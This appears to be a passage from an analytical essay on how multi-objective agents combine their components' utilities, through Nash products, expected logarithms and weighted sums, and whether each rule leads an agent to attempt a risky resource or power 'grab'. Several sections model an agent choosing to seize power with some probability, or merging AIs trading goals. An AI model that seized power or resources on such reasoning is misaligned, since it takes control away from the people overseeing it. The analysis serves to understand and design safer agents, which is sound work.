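Economists had worked out the theory behind this table by 1980, in the study of multiattribute utility, which deals with preferences over several things at once, such as wealth and health. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a type of risk aversion that can exist only when there is more than one attribute. Suppose an agent can choose between two fair coin tosses. The first gives both components 500 units or both half a unit. The second gives one component 500 units and the other half a unit, with the coin deciding which gets the 500. Each component has the same even chance of 500 units in both tosses, so neither component, considered alone, gives the agent a reason to prefer one toss. A multivariate risk-averse agent prefers the second toss, in which one component is certain to get 500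 units.

An agent that averages the plain product scores the shared toss at about 125,000 and the alternative at 250, so it is about as far from multivariate risk aversion as it could be. The expected logarithm, the weighted sum and the product of expectations all rank the two tosses equally, the last because it depends only on each component's expected value.

For agents that average a utility function over outcomes, a general test of attitude to multivariate risk is the sign of the function's cross derivative, which is its derivative with respect to one component's gain and then the other's. This measures whether one component's gain becomes more or less valuable as the other's grows. The agent is multivariate risk-averse if the cross derivative is negative and seeks this kind of risk if it is positive. The cross derivative is 1 for the product xy and 0 for ln x + ln y, because each term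 in the sum contains only one variable.

Epstein and Tanny (1980), in *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, credit Richard with the test and use the same idea to define greater correlation between two uncertain quantities. Their basic step moves a little probability from outcomes where one quantity is high and the other low to outcomes where both are high or both are low, in equal amounts, so that neither quantity's own distribution changes. They call an agent correlation-averse if every such step lowers its expected utility, and correlation-affine if every such step raises it.

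They show that an agent is indifferent to correlation exactly when its utility function is the sum of a function of the first quantity and a function of the second. The logarithm of a Nash product is such a sum, so its row in the table stays at 34.7%. The expected logarithm's caution therefore comes entirely from the curve it applies to each component separately, not from how it relates the components to each other.

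Epstein and Tanny also warn against relying on covariance in general, because a correlation-averse agent can still prefer the pair of quantities with the higher covariance. Covariance is a reliable guide only for utility functions of the form a(x) + b(y) + cxy, where c is a constant. The plain product of two gains has this form, but the geometric mean doesn't.

A later paper, *Decomposing the Cross Derivatives of a Multiattribute Utility Function*, separates two influences that Richard's test combines. One is the way in which the agent values combinations of attributes when nothing is uncertain. The other is the curve that it then applies to this value, which expresses its attitude to risk. For an agent that multiplies two gains, call the product V and the curve f(V). The cross derivative of f(xy) is

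f′(V) + V f″(V)

The first term is the preference for objectives succeeding together that comes from multiplying them, and it is positive if the agent prefers larger products. The second term is negative if f flattens as the product grows. With the plain product, f″ is zero, so only the first term remains. With the geometric mean, the second term cancels half of the first. With the logarithm, the terms are 1/V and −1/V, so they cancel completely.

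An agent that multiplies its objectives is therefore averse to correlation between them only if it applies a function more concave than the logarithm to the product V. One such function is −1/V, which ranks options with certain outcomes exactly as the Nash product does but raises the break-even chance in the running example to 99%. The instruction to multiply doesn't determine whether the agent should use the logarithm, −1/V or the plain product, which has a break-even chance of 0.012%.

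Richard found that, of three simple forms of utility function, the additive one lacks multivariate risk aversion and only what he called the "negative multiplicative form" has it. The minus sign is essential. Suppose two components have CARA utilities with α = 0.1, which have a ceiling of 1, and the composite's utility is

1 − (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

This agent multiplies its components' shortfalls from the ceiling and tries to keep the product small. One component close to its ceiling is enough to do that, so the agent prefers that at least one component does well whatever the outcome. Its break-even chance for the shared grab is 63%, compared with 39% if it added the same two utilities. Multiplication can thus make an agent more cautious about a shared risk than its components are, but only if it multiplies their shortfalls rather than their gains, as the Nash product does.

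### What averaging first leaves out

The product of expectations doesn't favor gambles in which everyone wins big at once, but it depends only on each component's expected utility, so it can't distinguish a fair division from a lottery over unfair ones. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Whitmeyer, 2026) describes the same problem for weighted sums. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two parties gets one unit and which gets nothing. With equal weights, the total is the same as if each party received half a unit for sure. A planner might care that the toss always leaves one party with nothing, but can't express this through the weights.

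The product of expectations also fails to distinguish the two options in this example. Each party expects half a unit under both, so each option scores a quarter. The expected product gives the toss a score of zero, and the expected logarithm gives it minus infinity. These two rules penalize the toss because they multiply within each outcome, and every outcome of the toss leaves one party with nothing.

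Whitmeyer instead starts from three conditions, one of which is that an unrelated background risk should not change how two gambles are ranked. He proves that any certainty equivalent satisfying them can be calculated by valuing the gamble under several sets of weights, applying a constant degree of risk aversion or risk-seeking to each total, and averaging the results. If "count only the first party" and "count only the second" have equal influence, each with a CARA coefficient of 1, the coin toss is worth 0.38 and the sure division 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the sure division, a preference that a single fixed set of weights can hide.

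### The same choice in reinforcement learning

The same problem arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible for each of several objectives. Somebody has to supply a function that turns the list of rewards into a single score. Under *scalarised expected returns* (SER), the agent averages the total reward for each objective over many runs and then applies the function. Under *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), it applies the function to the totals of each run and then averages the scores. If the function is the Nash product, SER is the product of expectations, and ESR is the expected product, or the expected logarithm of the product if the function includes a logarithm.

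Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) explain in *It's a matter of timescale* that SER suits decisions an agent repeats many times, while ESR suits decisions it makes once. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about average power use, throughput and delay, because over so many jobs its actual results come close to those averages. A patient who will undergo a treatment once cares about how good their own outcome is likely to be, and doesn't benefit from a good average across other patients.

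Mertens and colleagues also describe a third option, in which the agent applies the function to the rewards of every time step and adds up the results. All three can matter in one problem. In their example, a small firm assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose can injure a worker within a day, smaller doses can do harm over a month, and low exposure can do harm over years. A schedule that is safe on one timescale may be unsafe on another, so they argue that agents should optimise for several timescales together.

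By this standard the grab resembles the patient's treatment. The agent attempts it once, and if it fails, there won't be many more attempts over which to realise the average. That seems a good reason to average last, but the agent's caution still depends on its utility function. An ESR agent requires a 34.7% chance of success with the logarithm of the Nash product, 1.0% with the geometric mean, and 0.012% with the plain product.

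Several published methods average each objective over possible outcomes before combining them. *FairDICE* (2025) trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded behaviour to maximise a sum of flattening functions, each applied to the expected return on one objective. If the functions are logarithms, this is equivalent to maximising the product of expected returns. A reproduction study, *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), describes how a single parameter, which controls how strongly the agent favours balance, moves the method from a plain sum, through the Nash product, towards counting only the worst-off objective. With the linear, equal shares of the running example, changing this parameter would leave the break-even chance at 1.0%, because all of these versions use only expected returns.

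In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) built a method that can average returns either before or after scoring them, which let them compare the resulting behaviour directly. They begin with a small decision problem with three actions and two objectives, scored by the sum of the logarithms of the returns. The middle action scores ln 16, and the other two, which each favour one objective, score ln 9. An ESR agent picks the middle action. An SER agent tosses a fair coin between the two lopsided actions and scores ln 25, because it applies the logarithms to the average returns. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) would produce these scores. The coin toss would then average five on each objective, although no single run would return five on both.

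In this problem, the SER agent prefers the coin toss to either of the actions it mixes. An agent that maximises expected utility never has such a preference, because a mixture's expected utility can't exceed that of the best action in it.

Their main experiment on fairness uses a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers, with one objective for each group. The agents learned from a fixed dataset, and the researchers then sorted 100 episodes of their behaviour by which groups the taxi served. The ESR agent consistently served both groups within each episode. The SER agent served only the first group in some episodes and only the second in others, so its service was balanced only across episodes. In one situation, the taxi had already served the first group three times by the 25th time step. The ESR agent then switched to the second group, because another trip for the first would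 have added little to its score, while the SER agent kept serving the first.

In a maze task with three objectives, the SER agent achieved higher average returns than the ESR agent, but its returns varied much more from run to run. Kim and colleagues also tried a family of compromises between the two rules, and the taxi's behaviour changed gradually from one pattern to the other.

These experiments are good evidence that where the average is taken changes what a trained agent does, but weaker evidence about large gambles on resources. In the taxi task, the SER agent uses randomness to take turns between objectives, so one does well when the other does badly. When the objectives all gain from the same gamble on resources, they succeed or fail together, and the SER agent has no unevenness to balance. The experiments also used the logarithm for the ESR agent, so they did not test the plain product,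 whose preference for gambles with a large shared payoff is more troubling.

Another experiment tested risk-seeking objectives in a simulated four-legged robot, which had one objective for movement in each of two perpendicular directions. The researchers made each objective risk-seeking by replacing its return x with e^(x/50), a curve that steepens as x grows. When the agent added the two expected utilities with equal weights, the robot went in only one direction. When it added their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the expected utilities, the robot went one way in 67% of runs and the other way in 33%. Multiplication split the runs between the objectives, but each run was as one-sided as before, because the agent took expectations before multiplying and so left each objective risk-seeking.

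Averaging last is harder to implement. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, even in problems small enough to write out as a table. It also shows that when there are many objectives, an agent whose choices depend only on its current situation can't always come close to the best result. The agent needs to keep track of the reward it has already earned on each objective, as the taxi did when it switched to the second group. The paper's learning method does this, and in two simulated environments it substantially outperformed the best weighted sum. It also outperformed the best mixture of agents that each pursued a single objective, which is the kind of turn-taking the SER taxi learned.

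## Can the composite refuse a gamble that every component wants?

Suppose the grab in the running example has a one-in-five chance of success. Each component expects 5.5 units from the steady plan and 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 100.4 units from the grab, so both want the grab. An agent that maximizes the product of expectations also chooses the grab, because 100.4 × 100.4 is far larger than 5.5 × 5.5. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm values the grab at only about four units in total, so it chooses the steady plan, which is worth 11.

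The second agent has the caution predicted in the opening argument, but only because it overrules both of its components, which violates the Pareto condition. The two components have the same utility function and always share equally, so whenever one prefers the grab, the other does too. Any composite that respects their unanimous preferences therefore has to take the grab once p rises above 10/999. Harsanyi's theorem gives the same threshold, but it also assumes that the composite maximises expected utility. Here the Pareto condition is enough by itself, so giving up independence would not make the agent any more cautious. When the components win and lose together, caution has to come from their own utility functions or from a composite that overrules their shared preference.

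The expected product violates the Pareto condition in the opposite direction, by attempting the grab at odds that neither component would accept.

### Wishes beforehand and results afterwards

A defender of the cautious agent could reply that the components' final outcomes matter, not their preferences before the result is known. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that welfare economists can look at people's preferences *ex ante*, before uncertainty resolves, or *ex post*, after it has. This gives two versions of the Pareto condition. The expected logarithm fails only the ex ante version. It satisfies the ex post version because giving every component more in some outcome always raises that outcome's score.

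There can be good reasons to discount what everyone wants ex ante. The two duellists in Dietrich's example both wanted to fight, but only because each thought he would probably win. A planner might also reject a lottery that everyone likes if it is bound to leave somebody with nothing. Neither reason applies to the grab, since the components agree about the probabilities and get equal shares whether it succeeds or fails.

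A better defence is that the components' numbers may not describe their attitudes to gambles. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes two things that people call utility. One is a score that only ranks certain outcomes. The other, which Harsanyi's theorem requires, also records which gambles someone would accept. If a designer scores a component by counting its units, that score leaves open which gambles the component would accept. Taking the logarithm of the score then gives the component an attitude to risk without overruling an earlier one. But then the components themselves have logarithmic utility and are cautious about gambles.

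### The weighted sum behind every Nash choice

An agent that maximises the product of its components' expected gains accepts any gamble that all of them prefer, because the product rises when every expected gain is positive and rises. In a single decision, however, the product does little that a weighted sum couldn't do. Garrabrant proves that when an agent has a fixed set of options and can randomise between them, the option with the largest Nash product also has the largest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

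His proof measures each component's gain as a multiple of what it gets from the Nash choice. This change of units doesn't affect which option has the largest product, and it makes every component's gain from the Nash choice equal to 1. With weights that add up to 1, the weighted sum for the Nash choice is also 1.

Now suppose that some other option, B, had a weighted sum of 1 + ε, where ε is positive. The agent could take B with a small probability t and the Nash choice otherwise. If B gives component i a gain of bᵢ, the mixture gives it an expected gain of 1 + t(bᵢ − 1). The logarithm of a number near 1 is roughly that number minus 1, so the logarithm of the mixture's Nash product is about

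t[w₁(b₁ − 1) + … + wₙ(bₙ − 1)] = tε

This logarithm is zero for the Nash choice, so with a small enough t, the mixture would have a larger product than the Nash choice. This contradicts our assumption that the Nash choice has the largest product, so no such B exists. In the original units, the weight on each component's utility is wᵢ divided by that component's gain from the Nash choice.

The proof needs randomisation because the mixture must be an available option. The earlier decision problem had returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Without randomisation, (4, 4) has the largest product, but no weighted sum selects it. The two lopsided options average five for each component, so at least one of them beats (4, 4) whatever the weights. With randomisation, the Nash choice is a fair coin toss between the lopsided options. An equally weighted sum gives the toss and each lopsided option the same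 score of ten, so an agent that maximises that sum is indifferent between them.

The proof means that the product of expectations has no special source of caution. If it turns down a gamble on some menu, some weighted sum of the same components would either turn it down too or be indifferent. The rules differ when the menu changes, because an agent that adds keeps the same weights, while the product of expectations behaves like a weighted sum with new weights for each menu. The more a component stands to gain from the Nash choice, the less weight each unit of its utility gets.

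### Atlanta, Boston and California

Garrabrant illustrates the effect with a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as one agent deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and moving there would be much better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice. They will go if he gets the offer, and they want to decide now where to live if he doesn't.

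Garrabrant tells the story without utilities. The following numbers fit it, with both zero points at 0 and equal weights.

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If Boston is the fallback, Alice expects 2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so the product is 17.6. If Atlanta is the fallback, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.2, and the product is 18.04. The couple therefore plans to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come, although they prefer Boston when California isn't a possibility.

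This violates the independence axiom, under which adding the same 80% chance of California to both plans should not change the couple's preference. The preference reverses because the implied weights change. When Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the Nash choice gives Alice 2 and Bob 4, so one unit for Alice counts as much as two for Bob. Moving from Boston to Atlanta gives Alice one unit and takes three from Bob, which isn't worthwhile. With the chance of California added, the Nash choice gives them 2.2 and 8.2, so one unit for Alice counts as much as 3.7 for Bob, and the same exchange becomes worthwhile.

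The simplest case of this conflict is an older example, which the economist Peter Diamond used in 1967 to object to Harsanyi's use of independence. Epstein and Segal (1992) recount it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. If it is indifferent about who gets the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between giving the good to the first citizen and tossing a coin. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. The product of expectations also ranks the toss higher, scoring it at a quarter and the outright gift at zero. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises Diamond's example and finds that even very weak requirements for this kind of fairness are inconsistent with independence.

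The four rules therefore give up different things:

| Rule | Accepts what every component prefers | Satisfies independence |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes |
| Product of expectations | Yes | No |
| Expected logarithm | No | Yes |
| Expected product | No | Yes |

Epstein and Segal keep the Pareto condition but replace independence with a symmetry condition and a preference for randomising between equally good options that people disagree about. They prove that the composite must then rank options by a quadratic function of the components' expected utilities, such as the plain product of two gains. All of these functions increase with every component's expected utility, so a composite that gives up independence for fairness in this way still would not refuse the grab at a one-in-five chance.

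### When the lottery is over

A week later, Bob learns that he won't get the job. If the couple now compares the two remaining cities afresh, Boston scores 8 and Atlanta scores 3, so they should abandon their plan. Somebody could charge them a penny to switch. Diamond's government has a similar difficulty after the coin toss. It still has one good and two citizens, and the reasoning that justified the first toss seems to justify another, so it could go on tossing forever and never hand over the good.

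Epstein and Segal work through a case in which the composite maximizes the product of two people's utilities. There is one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 5 + 2 = 7, so the product is 49.

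Suppose the first person wins the toss. Carrying out the plan would leave the two with 12 and 2, a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser would leave them with 10 and 3, a product of 30. If the composite recalculates then, it breaks its promise to the winner. Both people can foresee this before the toss, so each expects 6.5 instead of 7. An agent that chose the product of expectations to respect unanimous preferences therefore ends up with a result that both components consider worse.

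The remedy is to count what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for the first person and 12 for the second. The composite adds these amounts to what each person gets now, then multiplies. The original plan scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196, and giving the loser all the money scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180, so the composite keeps to the plan. Epstein and Segal describe this as updating the weights, so that someone who had better prospects in the outcome that didn't happen counts for less afterwards. They find it compelling that a fair process should bind the people who went through it.

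Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows that this difficulty is closely tied to the choice of rule. He proves that a Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian if it is linear, which roughly means that everyone has the same expected utility whether they decide before or after the uncertainty resolves. Under a weaker condition, concavity, nobody can expect to gain by waiting. If we add Nash's requirement that removing unchosen options makes no difference, only utilitarian and egalitarian rules qualify. The Nash product is neither, so somebody will sometimes want to delay. In the couple's case, Bob wants to delay because he expects 8.2 if they agree on a plan now and 8.8 if they wait until they hear about the job.

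### A fair agreement or a preference?

Garrabrant replies to the penny argument that the couple won't pay. They chose Atlanta as part of a plan that gave Bob an excellent chance of California, and they still regard that chance as a reason to favour Alice. He calls such agents "updateless", meaning that they follow the policy that looked best before they made an observation and still care about the possibilities it ruled out. He thinks the couple could honour even a hypothetical agreement. If the offer came and went before they had discussed Atlanta and Boston, they could ask what they would have agreed to and do that.

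This reply is at least coherent. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, which derives independence from two assumptions about decisions made in stages. The first is that agents carry out their plans, and the second is that at each stage they consider only what can still happen. Someone who rejects the second assumption can violate independence and still carry out every plan, so the person selling the penny switch can't exploit them. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*.

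A less resolute couple could predict that they will choose Boston after a rejection and plan around it, an approach called sophisticated choice. With our numbers, they would have to accept the plan worth 17.6 because they couldn't trust themselves to carry out the better one. The essay at first presented this as another way to escape exploitation, but a later note adds Thornley's correction that such agents can still end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

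Some of Garrabrant's critics reply that independence survives if we describe the outcomes fully. For this couple, living in Atlanta after Bob has had his chance at California may be a different outcome from living in Atlanta when there was never a job, so they can value the two differently without violating any axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that this defence works for every possible pattern of choices, so independence would no longer rule anything out.

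Other critics accept the couple's behaviour but deny that it expresses a preference. They argue that institutions often follow inefficient or inconsistent rules for good practical reasons, and nobody concludes from this that the theory of rational preference is wrong. On this view, the Nash product is a procedure that two people with preferences use to settle a dispute, and calling it a form of rationality causes confusion. Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't. A person also has conflicting aims, and Garrabrant thinks it makes sense to be fair to those aims in the same way.

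The critics also point out that an insurance contract might serve the couple better. Bob could have Boston and compensate Alice, leaving both better off than the Atlanta plan would. Garrabrant agrees that if the two could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and make a side payment. He chose the example of where to spend the rest of their lives because it would be hard to compensate someone for losing that decision.

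Perhaps the most serious objection concerns agents that merge. Two agents negotiating a merger will want a result that can't be improved for one without harming the other. If they can randomise, every such result maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. So they can bargain once over the weights, using a Nash product if they like, and then build a successor that only maximises the weighted sum. Sometimes they will also need a coin toss. Suppose one AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same share turned into staples. A successor that weighted their utilities equally would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. The AI with the worse prospects would refuse that merger, but it might accept a coin toss to decide which goal the successor will have.

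*Geometric UDT* works out a proposal of this kind for a machine that is unsure what humans value. In its example, humans care about either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and they want whichever it is in both possible worlds. Filling both worlds with rainbows has an expected value of 100, and giving each world what its own humans want has an expected value of 95. A machine that chose its policy in advance by expected value alone would make rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies. The essay instead treats the two hypotheses as bargainers, and the machine chooses the policy with the largest product of their gains. Each gain is measured against the value, under that hypothesis, of simply acting on what the machine learns. This rules out making only rainbows.

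The resulting policy also maximises ordinary expected utility, with different probabilities attached to the hypotheses. This is much the same fact as Garrabrant's rescaling proof, applied to a menu of complete policies. The essay acknowledges that multiplication has its own weakness. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, a gain for one is a loss for the other, so no policy can give both a positive gain. The rule then can't rank a policy that benefits the remaining hypotheses above one that doesn't.

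Bargaining once over complete policies removes much of the disagreement. If Alice and Bob count one unit of her utility as 3.7 of his from the beginning and add, they will go to California if Bob gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't. They will carry out Garrabrant's whole plan, satisfy independence and never want to pay the penny. The approaches still differ over possibilities that the couple didn't consider when they set the weights. Someone who adds will apply the old weights, while Garrabrant's couple will ask what they would have agreed to had they thought of the possibility. Keeping the old weights is simpler and harder to manipulate, but asking what they would have agreed to offers some protection when those weights would leave one party with nothing.

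### Would the components rewrite the rule?

Whether an overruling composite can last depends on what its components are. Suppose they are agents themselves, such as shareholders or separate AI systems, and can change the rule by unanimous agreement. Under the expected logarithm, each component loses almost 95 units on average whenever the composite refuses the one-in-five grab. They wouldn't need to bargain over a replacement, since the weighted sum and the product of expectations would both accept the grab. They would have the same reason to change the rule before any particular gamble came up, as long as they expected some with a chance of success between 1.0% and 34.7%. They would also want to replace the expected product, which commits them to gambles that both think are bad.

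Under the product of expectations, the components share no such complaint at the start. But once a lottery is over, one party may want to reopen the agreement, as Bob does when he loses the job. The components in the health example would therefore agree beforehand to prevent renegotiation, because this raises each one's expectation from 6.5 to 7. Under a weighted sum with fixed weights, learning which outcome occurred gives no reason to depart from the original plan. A component might still want a larger weight, but it would have to take that weight from the others.

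If the components are only terms in a formula, they cannot object or vote, and an agent that maximises the expected logarithm is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a cautious utility function. It would use that function to judge a proposal to rewrite its rule, and would reject the change because the new rule would trade 11 units for a gamble worth about four. The conflict with the Pareto condition matters in practice only if the components have some power of their own, or if the composite is supposed to act on their behalf.

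A designer who isn't sure which kind of composite they have built could make the components cautious instead. If each component has logarithmic utility and the composite adds those utilities, it still refuses the grab below 34.7%, and the components now agree with the refusal.

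## When the components disagree about the grab

In the running example, the product of expectations and the weighted sum have the same break-even chance because the components win and lose together. The two rules can differ when a gamble is good for one component and bad for the other. An agent that adds compares the two changes by size, while an agent that multiplies compares them by proportion. With two equally weighted components, the agent that multiplies accepts a gamble if it raises one component's expected gain by a larger factor than it reduces the other's.

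Two components might disagree about a grab because only one of them would get the winnings, because they want different things, or because they estimate its chance of success differently.

### Winner takes all

In the earlier variant, where a successful grab gives component A all 1,000 units and component B nothing, the break-even chance under an equally weighted sum was still 1.0%.

Under the product of expectations, with both zero points at 0, the options tie when

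(1,000p + 0.5(1 − p)) × 0.5(1 − p) = 5.5 × 5.5

This quadratic equation has two solutions, about 6.4% and 93.5%. If the agent must choose one option outright, it takes the grab when p is between these values and the steady plan otherwise. At a 2% chance of success, the grab would multiply A's expectation by 3.7 and divide B's by 11, so the agent refuses. At 50%, it would multiply A's by 91 and divide B's by 22, so the agent accepts. At 99%, it would multiply A's by 180 and divide B's by 1,100, so the agent refuses again.

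B gets something only if the grab fails, so an agent would turn down a gamble for being too likely to succeed. A dislike of risk can't explain this, because the agent would refuse even a guaranteed success, which involves no risk but leaves B with nothing.

Adding risk makes the grab more acceptable. Suppose a fair coin decides, after a success, which component gets the 1,000 units. Each component then expects 500p + 0.5(1 − p), as in the original example, so the break-even chance returns to 1.0% and there is no upper limit. The agent was cautious because the gains were distributed unequally, and the coin makes them equal in expectation.

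A small transfer would nearly satisfy it too. If A gives B 5.5 of the 1,000 units after a success, or about half a percent of the prize, the agent accepts any grab with more than a 4.2% chance of succeeding.

The refusals also depend on the agent having to choose one option outright. Suppose it can instead decide at random whether to attempt the grab. The steady plan gives each component 5.5 units, so a small probability of attempting the grab raises the product if A's expected gain is larger than B's expected loss. The weighted sum favors the grab under the same condition. An agent maximizing the product will therefore sometimes attempt the grab whenever p exceeds 10/999. When the chance of success is 2%, it attempts the grab 37% of the time, and when the chance is 99%, about half the time. Software can easily generate random numbers, so a designer shouldn't count on the outright refusals.

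An agent that uses either of the other two ways of multiplying never attempts this grab, because both penalise any outcome that leaves a component with nothing. An agent that uses the expected product would gamble on a shared jackpot at odds of one in 8,300, but it would turn down this grab at any odds.

### Do people share this sense of fairness?

Some evidence suggests that people also prefer the balanced options that multiplication favours. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals. Each proposal affected three groups of equal size, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit or the wait for an appointment. In one scenario, one proposal would save two groups $101 per visit and the third $1, and another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against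 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

The researchers generated 19,657 scenarios in which every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units, and the two rules disagreed in 162 of them. They recruited 102 participants for each of four conditions, which differed only in the charts shown with the numbers. One condition had a chart that showed each proposal as an area, which corresponds to the sum, and another had a chart that showed it as a volume, which corresponds to the product. The third condition had both charts, and the fourth had neither.

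Each condition produced 216 responses to scenarios where the rules disagreed. Without charts, participants chose the Nash product's proposal 116 times and the sum's 37 times. With charts, they chose the product's 145 to 165 times and the sum's 24 to 38 times. Random guessing would have given each proposal about 72. The preference for the product held even when participants saw only the area chart, which should have favoured the sum. The no-chart result deserves less weight, because when both rules recommended the same proposal, those participants chose it in only 56 of 132 responses.

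The language model GPT-4 also favoured the product where the rules disagreed. But it may have been following some other rule, because it usually did no better than chance on this set of scenarios when the two rules agreed.

These are judgements of fairness, and they don't test attitudes to seeking power. Every benefit in the scenarios was certain, so the same proposal would have scored highest on the product of expectations, the expected logarithm and the expected product. Somebody who prefers $51 for every group might still gamble all three groups' benefits on a shared jackpot.

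### Opposed values

Components may also disagree because they have different goals. Suppose the first component's utility rises with how much the agent controls, and the second's is higher when the agent leaves other people's resources alone. The table gives each component's expected utility, averaged over success and failure, with both zero points at 0.

| Option | First component | Second component | Sum | Product |
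|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Grab | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that adds these utilities as they stand never attempts the grab. Randomising doesn't help it, because every mixture of the two options scores between 1 and 1.2.

An agent that multiplies also prefers the steady plan if it has to choose outright. If it can attempt the grab with probability q, the product becomes

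(0.2 + 0.8q) × (1 − q)

This is largest at q = 0.375, where the components expect 0.5 and 0.625 and the product is 0.3125. The multiplying agent is therefore bolder than the adding one. It treats a 37.5% chance of seizing power as a fair compromise between a component that wants to and one that doesn't. (Once the random device has picked the grab, the second component has every reason to reopen the agreement, as Bob did when he lost the job.)

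Multiplying all of the first component's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, but the sums become 3 for the steady plan and 10 for the grab, so the adding agent attempts the grab every time. Any factor above 1.25 would have this effect. For the multiplying agent, every product becomes ten times larger, so the best value of q is still 0.375.

The figure of 1.25 follows from Garrabrant's rescaling proof, in which each component's implied weight is inversely proportional to its gain from the Nash choice. Here the gains are 0.5 and 0.625, so the first component's weight is 1.25 times the second's. With exactly those weights, the adding agent is indifferent between the steady plan, the grab and every mixture of them.

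Scale invariance is attractive because it prevents a component from gaining influence through inflated utilities, but it also makes the agent ignore stakes that really are larger. If the grab were a catastrophe by the second component's standards, and we multiplied all of that component's utilities by a million to express this, the agent would still attempt the grab 37.5% of the time.

The agent does respond to changes in the zero points:

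| Zero points (first, second) | Probability of attempting the grab |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 37.5% |
| 0.2 and 0, the lowest each could get | 50% |
| 0.6 and 0.5, a fair coin toss between the options | 50% |
| 0 and 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 and 1, the steady plan | 0% |

In the last row, the second component has a veto because any chance of the grab would leave it with less than its zero point. The rule therefore excludes every option except the steady plan. A component that can't gain influence by exaggerating its scale may still gain some by exaggerating what it would have without an agreement.

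### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider the same rule for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. They treat each theory as a bargainer, weighted by the person's credence in it (the probability they assign to its being true). The person then maximises the product of the theories' expected gains. The main alternative is to maximise "expected choiceworthiness", a weighted sum of how good an option is according to each theory.

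The theories aren't really negotiating, so nothing determines the zero point, which is what each would get if they failed to agree. One possibility is the lowest utility each theory could receive. Another is a lottery that picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and does whatever that theory likes best. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories disagree about two options and the zero points are the lowest utilities, the Nash choice is this lottery.

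Greaves's lecture slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. The Nash choice is to eat meat with 90% probability, no matter how serious the wrong would be. By the same reasoning, a component that wants a grab and has a tenth of the weight would get it with 10% probability, however terrible the other components thought it was.

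The rule does better when it is applied to several issues together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give money to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters much more. If she applies the rule to each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she applies it to both as a single choice, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which follows common-sense morality on the killing and utilitarianism on the donation. In their example, the combined choice has a value of 9 under each theory, while the two coin tosses have an expected value of 0 under each.

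A component that strongly opposes a grab could similarly trade away influence over smaller matters to prevent it, but only if the agent considers those matters together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence on how the problem is divided as a serious defect. Nobody can consider all the decisions they will ever make together, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of James, who wants to divide a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare. He has some credence in a theory that favours each cause, and both theories value money spent on their preferred cause linearly. The Nash choice is to split the budget in proportion to his credences, which is what many people feel inclined to do. But the rule is indifferent between splitting the budget and tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt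 doubt that people who want to split would be equally happy with the coin. The rule makes James averse to "moral risk", the risk of an option being bad according to one of his theories, but gives him no extra aversion to ordinary uncertainty about what will happen. If an action is a gamble between extremely good and extremely bad outcomes according to every theory, the rule can favour it as much as one that is safe according to all of them.

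The product of expectations was risk-neutral in the running example for the same reason. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a reason to prefer adding. Their 2019 draft tentatively concludes that a version of the weighted sum is better overall, but the version published in 2024 calls it an open question which approach is better.

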